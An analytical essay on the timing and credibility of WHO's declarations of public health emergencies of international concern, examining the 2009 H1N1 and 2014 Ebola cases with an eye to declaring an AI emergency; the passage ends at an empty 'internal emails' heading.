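# Timing and credibility of international public health emergency declarations, and what they imply for declaring an AI emergency

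## How the World Health Organization declares an international health emergency

The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, declares a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) when a disease or another health threat in one country endangers people in others. The International Health Regulations (IHR), the binding rules on detecting, reporting and responding to health threats that cross borders, give the Director-General this power. The rules have 196 countries as parties, according to WHO's overview of them, *International Health Regulations*. Two successive Directors-General have made nine such declarations since 2009.

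Anyone with the power to declare an emergency can wait too long for proof while the threat grows, or can raise the alarm over something mild, so that fewer people listen next time. Critics have accused WHO of both mistakes. Anyone who had to declare an emergency over artificial intelligence (AI) would risk the same mistakes, with less agreement about what counts as a case and no past declarations to learn from.

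### From a list of diseases to a general test

Countries adopted the first International Health Regulations (IHR) in 1969 to cover six diseases. Amendments in 1973 and 1981 cut the list to cholera, yellow fever and plague, according to the Pan American Health Organization's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). In 1995 the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, asked for a substantial revision because travel and trade were growing and new diseases were appearing that the list didn't cover.

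*Coronavirus*, a comment for the think tank Chatham House (Clift, 2020), describes years of "desultory" negotiations before severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) spread between countries in 2002 and 2003. SARS came from a new coronavirus, so it was not on any list. Countries agreed on the new IHR in 2005, and the rules took effect on 15 June 2007.

The revision replaced the list with a general test. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the full current text, which sets three conditions for a PHEIC. It must be an "extraordinary event", it must endanger public health in other countries because the disease could spread across borders, and it must "potentially require a coordinated international response".

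In this test, "disease" means any illness or medical condition that could do significant harm, whatever its origin, so a chemical or radioactive release can qualify as well as a virus. A risk of spread is enough, and a joint response only has to be potentially necessary, so the Director-General does not have to wait for cases in a second country.

The definition sets no minimum number of cases, deaths or countries, and the IHR do not define "extraordinary". *Current practice in implementing the IHR provisions*, a set of slides by Dolea, the head of WHO's IHR secretariat, explains the word as "unusual/unexpected", which helps only a little. Without numbers, the definition can cover threats nobody has imagined, which was the point of the revision. However, two competent people with the same data can disagree about whether an event meets the definition, and an outsider has no simple way to check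 who is right.

### From a cluster of cases to a notification

The procedure starts with local health workers. Under Annex 1 of the International Health Regulations (IHR), every State Party (a country bound by the regulations) must have local workers who can detect more illness or death than expected for the place and season, and who report it to higher authorities immediately. National officials must be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, using the decision chart in Annex 2.

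A country must notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild virus or influenza of a new subtype, without working through most of the chart. Notification is the only automatic consequence, so some accounts are wrong to call these diseases automatic PHEICs. For everything else, including cholera, Ebola and illnesses of unknown cause, officials answer four questions.

- Is the effect on public health serious? An unusually large outbreak counts, and so does one that the country cannot handle without outside help.
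- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread across borders?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade? Inquiries from foreign officials or the international media are enough for a yes.

If officials answer yes to two of the chart's questions, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. The notification comes from a designated office, the National IHR Focal Point, which must be reachable at all times. When officials know too little to complete the chart, they should still consult WHO and keep it informed.

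This low bar is acceptable because notification to WHO is confidential and commits nobody to a declaration. The chart is meant to identify events that *may* turn out to be PHEICs, so it can work well even if most of the events it identifies never become one.

Governments may still prefer to keep quiet, since news of an outbreak can hurt their trade and tourism, so WHO can also act on reports from other sources. It must first ask the country concerned to verify the report, and the country has 24 hours to reply and share the available information. WHO then offers to help assess the risk. If the country declines, WHO should tell other countries what it knows when the danger is great enough to justify it.

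WHO must send all countries, in confidence, the information they need to protect themselves. But it may not make what a country has told it generally available to other states until one of several conditions is met. These include a PHEIC, confirmed international spread, and evidence that the country lacks the means to contain the outbreak.

According to Dolea's slides, WHO staff pick up a signal or receive a notification, verify it, write a rapid risk assessment, grade the event and start a response. During the risk assessment, they consider whether the event should go to an Emergency Committee, a panel of outside experts that advises the Director-General on a particular event.

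### The Committee's advice and the Director-General's decision

The Director-General forms a new Emergency Committee each time, and under Article 48 picks its members from a standing roster of experts, including at least one nominated by an affected country. The committee's size varies. Dolea lists 11 members and one adviser for polio, and 18 members and 12 advisers for COVID-19. Members elect a chair and now meet by video. WHO checks them for conflicts of interest before each meeting.

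Under Article 49 the Director-General provides the agenda, the evidence and any draft recommendations. Affected countries may present their views to the Committee but may not ask for a postponement to do so. The Committee then gives its opinion on whether the event is a PHEIC. Its members do not have to agree, and the report to the Director-General gives dissenting views without naming the members who hold them.

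The Director-General alone makes the decision. Article 12(4) requires him or her to consider information from the affected country, the Annex 2 chart, the Committee's advice, the scientific evidence, and an assessment of the risks to health, of international spread and of interference with traffic, but it doesn't rank these factors. The Director-General also selects the advisers, supplies their evidence and can overrule them. This makes it clear who is responsible for a bad decision, but it also makes future decisions hard to predict.

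By mid-2023, according to Dolea's count, Directors-General had convened committees for ten events and declared seven of them PHEICs. The other three were Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), yellow fever in 2016, and an Ebola outbreak in the Congolese province of Équateur in 2018.

Under Article 12, a Director-General who believes that a PHEIC is under way must first consult the affected country. If the country agrees, the existence of an emergency is settled, and the Director-General seeks the Committee's views on "appropriate temporary recommendations", meaning what to do about the emergency (Article 12(2)). The Committee is asked whether there is an emergency only if the two sides fail to agree within 48 hours (Article 12(3)). Summaries of the procedure nevertheless usually put the Committee before the decision, and for 17 years that was also the practice.

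If the affected country agrees that there is an emergency, its agreement can therefore save the time it takes to assemble a panel. A country that disagrees can present its views but cannot block the declaration.

Article 12 is better read as not always requiring the Committee to meet before the Director-General declares an emergency. Article 12(4) lists the Committee's advice among the things that the Director-General "shall consider", which could be read strictly as requiring a meeting first in every case, but Article 12(2) would then have almost no effect.

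Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus also acted on this reading when he cited Article 12(2) in WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). In remarks that WHO (2026) published three days later, he told reporters that this was the first time a Director-General had declared a PHEIC before convening a Committee.

### Recommendations, review and termination

After declaring a PHEIC, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations, which are non-binding advice to countries. They can cover travellers, luggage, cargo and medical supplies, and can be directed at affected countries or at others. In Dolea's tally of seven PHEICs, all seven sets of recommendations dealt with surveillance and the public health response, five with travellers, five with access to treatments, four with research and three with mass gatherings.

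Temporary recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them, for up to three months at a time, so the Committee meets roughly every three months. The recommendations cannot continue past the second World Health Assembly after the declaration, under Article 15.

To end a PHEIC, the Director-General consults the affected countries, seeks the Committee's views and decides that the event no longer meets the definition. An affected country may also propose ending the PHEIC. Afterward, the Director-General may still issue temporary recommendations to stop the disease from coming back. For long-running risks, the Director-General may instead issue standing recommendations, which take longer and require advice from a separate Review Committee.

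### What a declaration does, and what it cannot do

A PHEIC is mostly a signal. Clift describes its purposes as telling countries to act urgently, raising money for poorer ones, and funding research on treatments, vaccines and tests. Clift adds that it obliges countries to share information with WHO, though under Article 6 that duty begins earlier, when a country notifies WHO of a possible emergency.

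A declaration also expands WHO's own role. WHO may offer an affected country further help, including international teams for on-site assessments, and since the 2024 amendments it must work to remove barriers to vaccines, medicines and other supplies. Governments, manufacturers and funders can also write contracts and funding rules under which a declaration triggers an order or a payment. These arrangements lie outside the IHR and are easy to lose track of. The committee that reviewed the IHR after COVID-19 asked WHO to specify in each statement which actions it expected from countries, such as vaccine work, funding and the release of stockpiles.

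A declaration cannot compel a country to act, because the temporary recommendations issued with it are by definition only advice. Article 43 also lets countries adopt stricter measures of their own, within limits. A country that turns back foreign travellers or goods, or delays them for more than 24 hours, must give WHO its reasons and review the measure within three months. WHO may ask the country to reconsider but cannot penalize it for refusing. Several member states did not follow the recommendations during the first PHEIC, in 2009, according to *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)*.

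Declaring a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) can work only by persuasion, so it is troubling that, as Clift concedes, hardly anyone outside the field knows what a PHEIC is. Clift also reports a former WHO legal counsel's view that the PHEIC may not be effective at getting governments to act.

Another complaint is that the status is all or nothing. The same review committee proposed a lower-level notice for events that need an urgent response but fall short of a PHEIC. Dolea answers that telling countries that a Committee will meet already serves as an alert. The 2024 amendments added the pandemic emergency, a level above an ordinary PHEIC.

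### The declarations to date

The table covers every PHEIC up to 5 December 2026. Most of the dates to 2023 come from Dolea.

| Event | Declared | Ended | Length in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009 | 10 August 2010 | 16 |
| Polio | 5 May 2014 | In force | 151 so far |
| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 | 29 March 2016 | 20 |
| Zika virus and neurological complications | 1 February 2016 | 18 November 2016 | 10 |
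| Ebola, eastern Congo | 17 July 2019 | 26 June 2020 | 11 |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | 5 May 2023 | 39 |
| Mpox | 23 July 2022 | 11 May 2023 | 10 |
| Mpox (second declaration) | 14 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 | 13 |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo virus), Congo and Uganda | 17 May 2026 | In force | 7 so far |

The polio emergency has lasted almost four times as long as the one for COVID-19, and its Committee met for the 45th time in May 2026, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status*. In 2015, the Director-General widened it to include outbreaks caused by strains descended from the weakened virus in oral vaccine. The recommendations reached the two-Assembly limit that same year, but the Assembly endorsed their continuation, as it did for COVID-19 in 2021.

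The polio emergency is still in force even though cases have been falling. *Wild Poliovirus Transmission Persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan* (Bukhari, 2026) reports that the virus still circulates in those two countries, vaccine-derived outbreaks continue elsewhere and funding is short. WHO declared the emergency in the context of eradication, and when the goal is zero cases, any remaining transmission looks like a reason to continue. At each review, ending the emergency carries a visible risk, while continuing it carries almost none.

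The rules do little to bring an emergency to an end. The three-month limit in Article 15 applies to the recommendations, while the emergency itself has no expiry date. In February 2023 the polio Committee acknowledged concerns about the "lengthy duration" of the polio PHEIC and encouraged discussion of standing recommendations as an alternative. More than three years later the PHEIC is still in force. An event in its thirteenth year is hard to call extraordinary, and a declaration that stays in force this long presumably alarms people less, though that effect is difficult to measure.

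### Detection delay, decision delay and false alarms

The table gives the date of each declaration. To judge whether a declaration was late, we also need to know when the event began and when the authorities recognised it. *Detection delay* is the time from the start of an event to its recognition, and *decision delay* is the time from recognition to the declaration. If an outbreak begins on 1 March, the health ministry identifies it on 1 June and the Director-General declares a PHEIC on 5 June, the detection delay is three months and the decision delay is four days. That declaration could be the fastest on record when measured from recognition, yet disastrously late when measured from the start of the outbreak.

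Detection delay and decision delay have different remedies. Laboratories, trained health workers and honest reporting shorten detection delay. Quicker procedures, a lower threshold (the level of evidence or severity needed to declare an emergency) or a bolder Director-General shorten decision delay, but they don't help with an outbreak that no one has noticed.

Almost all the deadlines in the IHR apply to the second stretch, and they cover only its beginning. Countries have 48 hours to assess an urgent report, 24 hours to notify WHO and 24 hours to answer its questions. Consultation over a PHEIC lasts 48 hours at most before the matter goes to the Committee. The Director-General has no deadline for convening a Committee or for deciding whether to declare a PHEIC.

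The date an outbreak is recognized is somewhat ambiguous. A local doctor may suspect an outbreak weeks before a laboratory confirms it, and the health ministry may know before WHO does. Choosing a later date lengthens the delay before recognition and shortens the delay between recognition and declaration, so any comparison between cases has to define recognition the same way.

A *false alarm* is a declaration about an event that turns out not to warrant it. This is the hardest of the three terms to apply because a PHEIC is defined by risk. A Director-General can be right to declare on the evidence available at the time and still see the outbreak fade, and a good response can make a real danger look exaggerated afterwards. A fair judgment has to consider both that evidence and the eventual outcome. Critics have often looked only at the outcome, and their criticism can influence later decisions.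 Clift suggests that accusations of overreaction to H1N1 in 2009 may have contributed to the delay over Ebola in 2014.

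## The 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic and the charge of overreaction

The accusations Clift had in mind concern the first emergency WHO declared under the revised IHR. In April 2009 a new H1N1 influenza virus appeared in Mexico and California. The press called it swine flu because it carried genes from pig viruses. Director-General Margaret Chan declared a PHEIC within days and a pandemic less than seven weeks later. Most patients recovered without treatment, and some governments had ordered far more vaccine than people wanted. By early 2010 European parliamentarians were looking into a motion titled "Faked pandemics".

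Much of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011). A committee of outside experts, led by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, wrote the report after reading WHO's internal documents and questioning its staff, advisers and critics.

### From La Gloria to phase 6

By early March 2009, Mexican surveillance had detected small outbreaks of influenza-like illness, which officials took for the end of the ordinary flu season. One of them, in the pig-farming community of La Gloria in Veracruz, reached 444 cases among about 2,600 people by 6 April. WHO's regional office for the Americas saw local press reports about it and asked Mexico to verify them. On 12 April, Mexico confirmed the outbreak and said it might be a PHEIC under the Annex 2 chart.

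Meanwhile, two children in neighbouring counties of southern California had fallen ill at the end of March and recovered. In mid-April the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that both had carried a previously unknown influenza virus. On 23 April laboratories in Canada and the United States found the same virus in samples from Mexico. By the next day Mexico had nearly 1,000 cases, most unconfirmed, and 59 deaths. Young and previously healthy people were becoming severely ill, which seldom happens with seasonal flu.

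Chan declared a PHEIC on 25 April, after her Emergency Committee met by telephone that day and agreed that one was under way. The decision delay was two days if recognition means the laboratory match, or 13 days if it means Mexico's message of 12 April. The detection delay, from the first recorded outbreaks to the match, was at least about seven weeks.

The PHEIC was only one of two alarms. WHO also had a scale of numbered phases for influenza, and Chan moved up it separately.

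| Date | Decision | Known spread at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 April 2009 | PHEIC; phase stays at 3 | Mexico and the United States |
| 27 April 2009 | Phase 4 | Also Canada, Spain and the United Kingdom |
| 29 April 2009 | Phase 5 | 148 confirmed cases in nine countries |
| 11 June 2009 | Phase 6, a pandemic | 26,563 confirmed cases in 73 countries (9 June) |
| 10 August 2010 | End of phase 6 and of the PHEIC | Confirmed cases in more than 214 countries and territories |

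### What the phases measured and what phase 6 set off

The phases came from WHO's guidance on preparing for an influenza pandemic, which has no legal force. WHO wrote the first version in 1999, two years after a bird flu virus, H5N1, infected people in Hong Kong, and revised it in 2005 and 2009. The 2009 revision took 17 months and happened to go online on 25 April, the day WHO declared the PHEIC.

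In the 2009 version, phases 1 to 3 range from viruses circulating only in animals to sporadic human cases or small clusters. Phase 4 begins when a virus spreads between people well enough to sustain outbreaks in a community. Phase 5 requires such outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region (WHO divides the world into six), and phase 6 requires them in another region as well. Phases 4 to 6 don't depend on how ill people become, so a virus that caused only mild illness would reach phase 6 if it spread widely enough.

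Two days before the move to phase 6, Keiji Fukuda, who led WHO's influenza response, told reporters that the move would mean the virus was spreading more widely, not that more people were getting seriously ill. Chan described the pandemic as moderate in the same speech in which she declared it.

But governments had tied decisions to the phase number. The PHEIC of 25 April had brought little more than advice to watch for unusual outbreaks, followed two days later by advice to keep borders open. After phase 5, WHO began shipping antiviral drugs to Mexico and 71 low-income countries. Phase 6 mattered most for vaccines, because several European countries had signed "sleeping contracts" with manufacturers that would take effect when WHO declared a pandemic. Many of these contracts were signed in 2006 and 2007, after the bird flu scare. National pandemic plans were also tied to the phases. Klaus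 Stoehr, who had led WHO's pandemic planning until 2007, later said that the planning he took part in had always assumed a severe event, and that phase 6 was meant to make governments start their plans whether or not they thought it urgent.

That assumption came from H5N1, which had killed about 60% of the people with confirmed infections. Planners who expect a virus that deadly have little reason to measure spread and severity separately.

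### The case against WHO

The fullest case against WHO was *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (Flynn, 2010), which Paul Flynn, a British member of parliament, wrote for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of national parliamentarians from 47 countries. It came out within days of *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (Cohen and Carter, 2010), an investigation for the *British Medical Journal*. Their combined argument was that WHO had for years described a pandemic as a catastrophe, dropped that description while a fairly mild virus was spreading, and declared a pandemic five weeks later. They added that the declaration activated lucrative contracts for drug companies, that WHO took advice on it from a committee whose members it refused to name, and that some of WHO's influenza advisers had accepted money from those companies. They concluded that nobody outside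 WHO could check whether the decision was honest.

Until 4 May 2009, WHO stated on a page of its website that an influenza pandemic results in epidemics worldwide "with enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO staff removed the phrase that day without leaving any notice of the change, and a day later the page read that pandemics "can be either mild or severe". A spokeswoman said the old definition had been an error.

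Fred Hayden, the influenza specialist who wrote WHO's 2004 guidance on antiviral drugs in a pandemic, confirmed to Cohen and Carter that Roche, the maker of the antiviral Tamiflu, was paying him for lectures and consultancy at the time. The guidance encouraged countries that planned to use antivirals to stockpile them in advance. Hayden also said that the experts had filled in declarations of interest for the 2002 meeting that led to the guidance, and that he favoured openness about them. WHO had published neither the payments nor the declarations, and Chan's office refused to release the forms. Cohen and Carter did not show that any payment had changed the advice, and they called it sensible to plan for the worst. They objected that WHO gave readers no way to judge whether the payments had influenced the guidance.

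The costs were clearest in France. According to Flynn, the French government ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and cancelled 50 million of them. By March 2010 only 5.7 million people had been vaccinated. The bill came to €365 million, or about €64 for each person vaccinated, and 25 million doses were due to expire at the end of the year. France had recorded 312 deaths from H1N1. In Germany, the United Kingdom, Italy and Ireland, too, only about a tenth of the population had accepted vaccination by December 2009. Poland had refused to buy on the manufacturers' terms, which included full government liability for side effects and prices two to three times those of seasonal vaccine. JP Morgan expected the manufacturers to make $7 billion to $10 billion in profit.

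Flynn most feared the effect on the next emergency. He wrote that health authorities had "cried 'wolf'" so often that people might ignore a worse disease and refuse the vaccine for it. The Assembly adopted his criticisms on 24 June 2010 in PACE's *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010). Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO Flu Misconduct Debate Polarising As Independent Review Advances* (2010) reported a vote of 60 to one, with one abstention.

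### How many people died

In 2010 the critics relied on a misleading count. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths worldwide, which looked trivial beside WHO's estimate that seasonal influenza kills 250,000 to 500,000 people a year. However, the confirmed count leaves out everyone who died without being tested, while the seasonal figure comes from statistical models that try to include untested deaths. *Preliminary Estimates of Mortality and Years of Life Lost* raised this objection during the debate.

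Dawood, Iuliano and colleagues (2012) produced the first comparable global estimate in *Estimated global mortality associated with pandemic influenza A H1N1 virus circulation*. They took rates of illness, and of death among the ill, from mostly richer countries and adjusted them for how much deadlier respiratory disease is elsewhere. *CDC estimate of global H1N1 pandemic deaths*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, gives their central figures as 201,200 deaths from respiratory disease and 83,300 from heart disease and strokes brought on by the infection, together about 15 times the confirmed count. The range is wide, from 151,700 to 575,400 deaths in the virus's first year (CDC, 2012). About 80% of the dead were under 65, and just over half lived in Africa and Southeast Asia, where few laboratories were testing.

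A second study, *Global Mortality Estimates for the 2009 Influenza Pandemic from the GLaMOR Project* (2013), used actual death records for 2009 from countries with about 35% of the world's population and projected from them to the rest. It estimated 123,000 to 203,000 pandemic respiratory deaths in the last nine months of 2009. It also applied the same method to an average earlier flu season, a calculation that was missing in 2010, and got 148,000 to 249,000 deaths. By this estimate, the pandemic killed about as many people as ordinary flu does, or slightly fewer, but those who died were younger. People under 65 accounted for 62% to 85% of the pandemic deaths and only 19% of those in an average season.

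Dutch data show the same pattern in a rich country. *Comparing Pandemic to Seasonal Influenza Mortality* attributes 612 deaths in the Netherlands to the pandemic and 1,956 to an average season. Among children under five, it attributes 77 deaths to the pandemic and 16 to an average season. Because those who died in the pandemic were younger, the totals for years of life lost were much closer, at about 15,800 for the pandemic and 17,900 for an average season.

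I don't think this vindicates either side. The disease was much worse than it appeared from the confirmed count, especially in places that European parliamentarians were not considering. It was also far milder than the pandemic governments had prepared for, since WHO's planning figure had been 2 million to 7.4 million deaths.

### The decision of April 2009

The critics mix up three questions: whether Chan was right to declare a PHEIC in April, whether the pandemic phases were a sound trigger for spending, and whether WHO's secrecy did harm regardless of whether its decisions were right.

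Chan has a strong case for declaring the PHEIC. On 25 April, a new virus was spreading between people in two countries and killing young adults. The count of 59 deaths among about 1,000 cases was an unreliable guide to the fatality rate, since most of those cases were unconfirmed and mild ones easily go uncounted, but it gave no grounds for calm. All three conditions in the IHR definition were clearly met. Flynn criticized the June pandemic declaration and what followed, and said little about the PHEIC.

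Later evidence was still worrying. Of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals between late March and 1 June, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those 58 died. In August, a panel advising the US president still described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. The midpoint and upper end of that range proved about five times too high. The Fineberg committee concluded that severity was still very uncertain well after countries had to order vaccine, and that criticism is fair only if it rests on what people knew at the time.

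The April declaration did do harm. Several countries banned pork from North America, although pork did not carry the infection, and one ordered the slaughter of all its pigs. Mexico suffered badly from lost trade and travel. But some governments had cancelled flights or halted trade before Chan declared the emergency, so it is hard to say how much of this damage the declaration added.

WHO's actions after June are easier to criticize. Stoehr thought it had missed signs from the southern hemisphere's winter that the disease was mild. Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist who studies how people understand risk, told Cohen and Carter that WHO had kept its estimate of 2 billion likely cases even after that winter. The European Union's disease agency scaled back its crisis work in January 2010, while WHO stayed at phase 6 until August. Fukuda answered that he would rather see a moderate pandemic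 with plenty of vaccine than a severe one with too little. That is a good reason to order vaccine early, but a weaker reason to keep the highest alert in place for 14 months.

### The design of the phases

Flynn repeated a claim by Wolfgang Wodarg, the German epidemiologist and former Assembly member behind the "Faked pandemics" motion, that WHO could declare a pandemic only because it had lowered the threshold. WHO's pandemic plans don't support this. The 1999 plan did refer to serious illness and death being likely in at least one part of the population, which reads much like a severity test. But the 2005 plan, in force until the day of the PHEIC, defined the pandemic phase as increased and sustained transmission in the general population. It listed severity only among the factors that might help to distinguish phases 3, 4 and 5. H1N1 would have reached phase 6 under those rules too. In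 May 2009 WHO changed a loose description on a web page, and it did so in a way that invited suspicion.

The phases were still badly designed for how governments used them. Whether a country needs tens of millions of doses depends on the disease's severity as well as its spread, but phase 6 measured only spread. The Fineberg committee found the scale needlessly complex, with more stages than there were different responses, and suggested cutting it to three. It also faulted WHO for lacking a consistent measure of severity. Officials used "mild" and "moderate" without defining them, sometimes to describe a patient's illness and sometimes to describe the whole pandemic.

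Adding a severity test to phase 6 would have delayed vaccine orders. The first vaccine arrived about five months after governments ordered it, so a government that waited for solid data on severity would have received its doses after much of the danger had passed. WHO had considered a fixed severity index in 2008 and rejected it because conditions vary so much between countries, and the Fineberg committee wanted severity measured separately and kept out of the definition of a pandemic. Governments would do better with contracts that reserve production early and let them reduce the order later. France achieved part of this by cancelling 50 million doses after ordering them.

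Some of the surplus arose, regardless of the phases, because governments had ordered vaccine assuming each person would need two doses. Trials then showed that one was enough in most cases.

The scale was also less automatic than it looked. At the World Health Assembly in May 2009, several countries pleaded with WHO not to move to phase 6 without good evidence of sustained transmission elsewhere. John Mackenzie, who chaired the Emergency Committee, told Fineberg's panel that the move had many ramifications and that the advisers "wanted to be absolutely certain" first. Some committee members thought afterwards that phase 6 had come too late, and none of those who replied to the panel's questions thought it had come too early. When a trigger has large consequences, people have a reason to argue about whether its conditions have been met, even if those conditions are written down.

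### Undisclosed interests and trust

The Fineberg committee found no evidence of malfeasance, or of commercial interests influencing or trying to influence WHO's advice or decisions. Chan had already written in a June 2010 letter, quoted in *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic* (Mara, 2010), that such interests had "not for one second" entered her decision-making. The timing also favours WHO, because anyone rigging the decision for vaccine makers would have wanted phase 6 quickly, and WHO delayed declaring it.

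The committee was not fully independent, however. Cohen and Carter noted that 13 of its 29 members came from the IHR roster of experts, and that one member was Mackenzie, whose work the committee was supposed to review. He later resigned from the panel and appeared before it as a witness. Choosing members this way was careless for an inquiry into conflicts of interest, but it doesn't invalidate the finding, which rests on wide access to internal papers.

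The panel largely sided with the critics on secrecy. WHO had kept the names of the Emergency Committee's members confidential until August 2010. It then emerged that five members and an adviser had declared potential conflicts of interest, none of which WHO had judged serious enough to exclude anyone. Mackenzie defended the anonymity, arguing that drug companies, makers of diagnostic tests and governments would have pressed members hard. Of the nine participants who answered the panel's questions, five favoured disclosure and four opposed it. The panel concluded that WHO should have published the names from the start. Secrecy is common for a committee that meets for one day, but the Emergency Committee served for more than 15 months.

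WHO also defended itself poorly. It stopped its regular press conferences on the pandemic after declaring phase 6. Allegations that it had hurried the declaration to benefit the industry began in July 2009, but WHO did not formally respond until 3 December. By then many people suspected it of hiding something, and although its decision was probably honest, it could not easily prove this. The harm to its reputation did not depend on whether the decision was right. How much the affair reduced public trust is harder to establish, since the mildness of the disease and worries about side effects also lowered demand for the vaccine.

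### Did the criticism make WHO slower in 2014?

Clift plausibly suggests that the reaction to H1N1 made WHO slower to act on Ebola. The same Director-General made both decisions, and she had spent much of 2010 answering accusations that the pandemic was fake. But a possible motive and the order of events do not show that the criticism caused the delay. Direct evidence would be a message, meeting minutes or testimony in which someone involved in the 2014 decision gave the H1N1 criticism as a reason to wait.

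The closest written evidence from the aftermath of 2009 that criticism made WHO more cautious is a 2011 passage by the Fineberg committee. It observed that WHO appeared to have set "a rather high threshold" for declaring a PHEIC, and named three other events that might have qualified: Nipah virus in Bangladesh in 2009, cholera in Haiti in 2010 and polio in central Asia in 2010. This supports the view that WHO was sparing with declarations well before Ebola. But the committee thought the reason was probably a different one, that declaring a PHEIC had turned out to take so much staff time and money. Its report also came three years before WHO had to decide on Ebola in 2014, so it could not address that decision.

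A lack of money could also explain WHO's hesitation in 2014. The committee had recommended a contingency fund of at least $100 million that WHO could draw on in an emergency, but five years after the pandemic, Fineberg knew of no steps towards creating it, according to CIDRAP's *Fineberg*. An organization without reserves may hesitate to declare an emergency if it cannot pay for the response, regardless of how critics judged its last declaration.

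Two further facts weaken the claim that criticism of WHO's response to H1N1 caused its delay over Ebola in 2014. WHO was already hesitating in May 2009, before the accusations began, because governments had asked it to. And Chan declared the polio PHEIC in May 2014, three months before the one for Ebola, so the criticism had not made her unwilling to declare any emergency. The polio declaration is limited evidence, however, because it was an easier case, with an eradication programme in place and no dormant vaccine contracts that the announcement would trigger. On this evidence, it is reasonable to believe that the experience of 2009 made WHO more cautious, but the documents of 2009 to 2011 cannot show that it caused the delay in 2014.

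## The 2014 West African Ebola epidemic and the late declaration

Less than four years after ending the H1N1 emergency, Chan had to decide whether to declare one for Ebola, a virus that spreads through contact with the body fluids of people who are ill or have died from it. The outbreak began in Guinea at the end of 2013 and spread to Liberia and Sierra Leone. The largest earlier outbreak, in Uganda in 2000, had infected 425 people. This one had about 28,600 reported cases and killed more than 11,000 people. Chan declared a PHEIC on 8 August 2014, 139 days after a laboratory had identified the virus, compared with two days in 2009.

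### Three months without a diagnosis

The first known patient was an 18-month-old boy in Meliandou, a village of 31 households in Guinea's forest region, according to WHO's *Origins of the 2014 Ebola epidemic* (2015). He fell ill on 26 December 2013 and died two days later. The disease then killed members of his family, as well as midwives, traditional healers and hospital staff who had treated them.

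On 24 January the head of the village health post told district officials about five rapidly fatal cases of severe diarrhoea. Local investigators came the next day, and a larger team, including staff from Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders), followed on 27 January. Microscopy showed bacteria in the patients' samples, so the team thought the disease was probably cholera, which is common in the area. Five days later one of the boy's relatives carried the virus to Conakry, the capital, and died in a hospital where nobody suspected Ebola or took precautions against it.

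Guinea's health ministry issued its first alert on 13 March, and WHO's African office opened a file on suspected Lassa fever, another viral disease. On 22 March the Institut Pasteur in Lyon confirmed that the virus was Zaire, the deadliest species of Ebola. Guinea notified WHO the same day.

The detection delay was therefore 86 days, 57 of which came after the health post had raised the alarm. The village health worker did what the IHR call for, but nobody tested for Ebola. By the time of the diagnosis, a few infected people had crossed into Liberia and Sierra Leone, where the authorities missed them, as WHO's *Factors that contributed to undetected spread of the Ebola virus and impeded rapid containment* (2015) describes.

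Weak surveillance was common well beyond these three countries. By November 2014, only 64 countries had told WHO that they had the detection and response capacities the IHR require. Another 81 had asked for more time, and 48 had not replied. These figures rely on governments' own reports and come from the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), a group of outside experts who reviewed WHO's response.

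### From notification to declaration

| Date | Event | Reported toll at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 23 March 2014 | WHO announces the outbreak | 49 cases, 29 deaths |
| 31 March | MSF calls the epidemic unprecedented | 122 suspected cases, 78 deaths in Guinea |
| 8 April | WHO warns publicly of an unusually difficult outbreak | More than 100 deaths |
| 20–23 June | MSF says the epidemic is out of control | 528 cases, 337 deaths |
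| 6–7 August | The Emergency Committee meets for the first time | 1,711 cases, 932 deaths (4 August) |
| 8 August | Chan declares a PHEIC | As above |
| 29 March 2016 | Chan ends the PHEIC | About 28,600 cases, more than 11,000 deaths |

In March, MSF was worried about where the cases were. Its teams had worked in nearly all the recent Ebola outbreaks, which had mostly stayed in remote places, but now there were cases in four towns and in the capital. In MSF's *Guinea* (2014), Mariano Lugli, its coordinator in Conakry, described "an epidemic of a magnitude never before seen" in how widely the cases were scattered. *Officials say Ebola outbreak could last months* (Diallo, 2014) reported that Fukuda made much the same point for WHO a week later.

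By June MSF was the only aid organisation treating Ebola patients, and it had run out of teams to send to new sites. Bart Janssens, its director of operations, told reporters on 20 June that the outbreak was "totally out of control", according to Dilorenzo (2014), in *Doctors Without Borders*. In its full statement, *Ebola in West Africa*, MSF reported patients in more than 60 places across three countries and asked WHO and governments for medical staff, training and people to trace contacts. WHO declared an international emergency seven weeks later.

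The decision delay, from the laboratory's confirmation to the PHEIC declaration, was 139 days. Using the ministry's alert of 13 March instead of the confirmation would make the detection delay 77 days and the decision delay 148, so the choice of date matters little here. Reported cases multiplied 35-fold between WHO's first announcement and the declaration. Even so, the toll on 8 August was only about 6% of the final case count and 8% of the deaths. There was still a great deal to prevent in August, though an earlier declaration would not necessarily have prevented most of it.

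These counts are also too low. Guinea's health ministry gave WHO only the confirmed cases and left out suspected and probable ones.

### The internal emails

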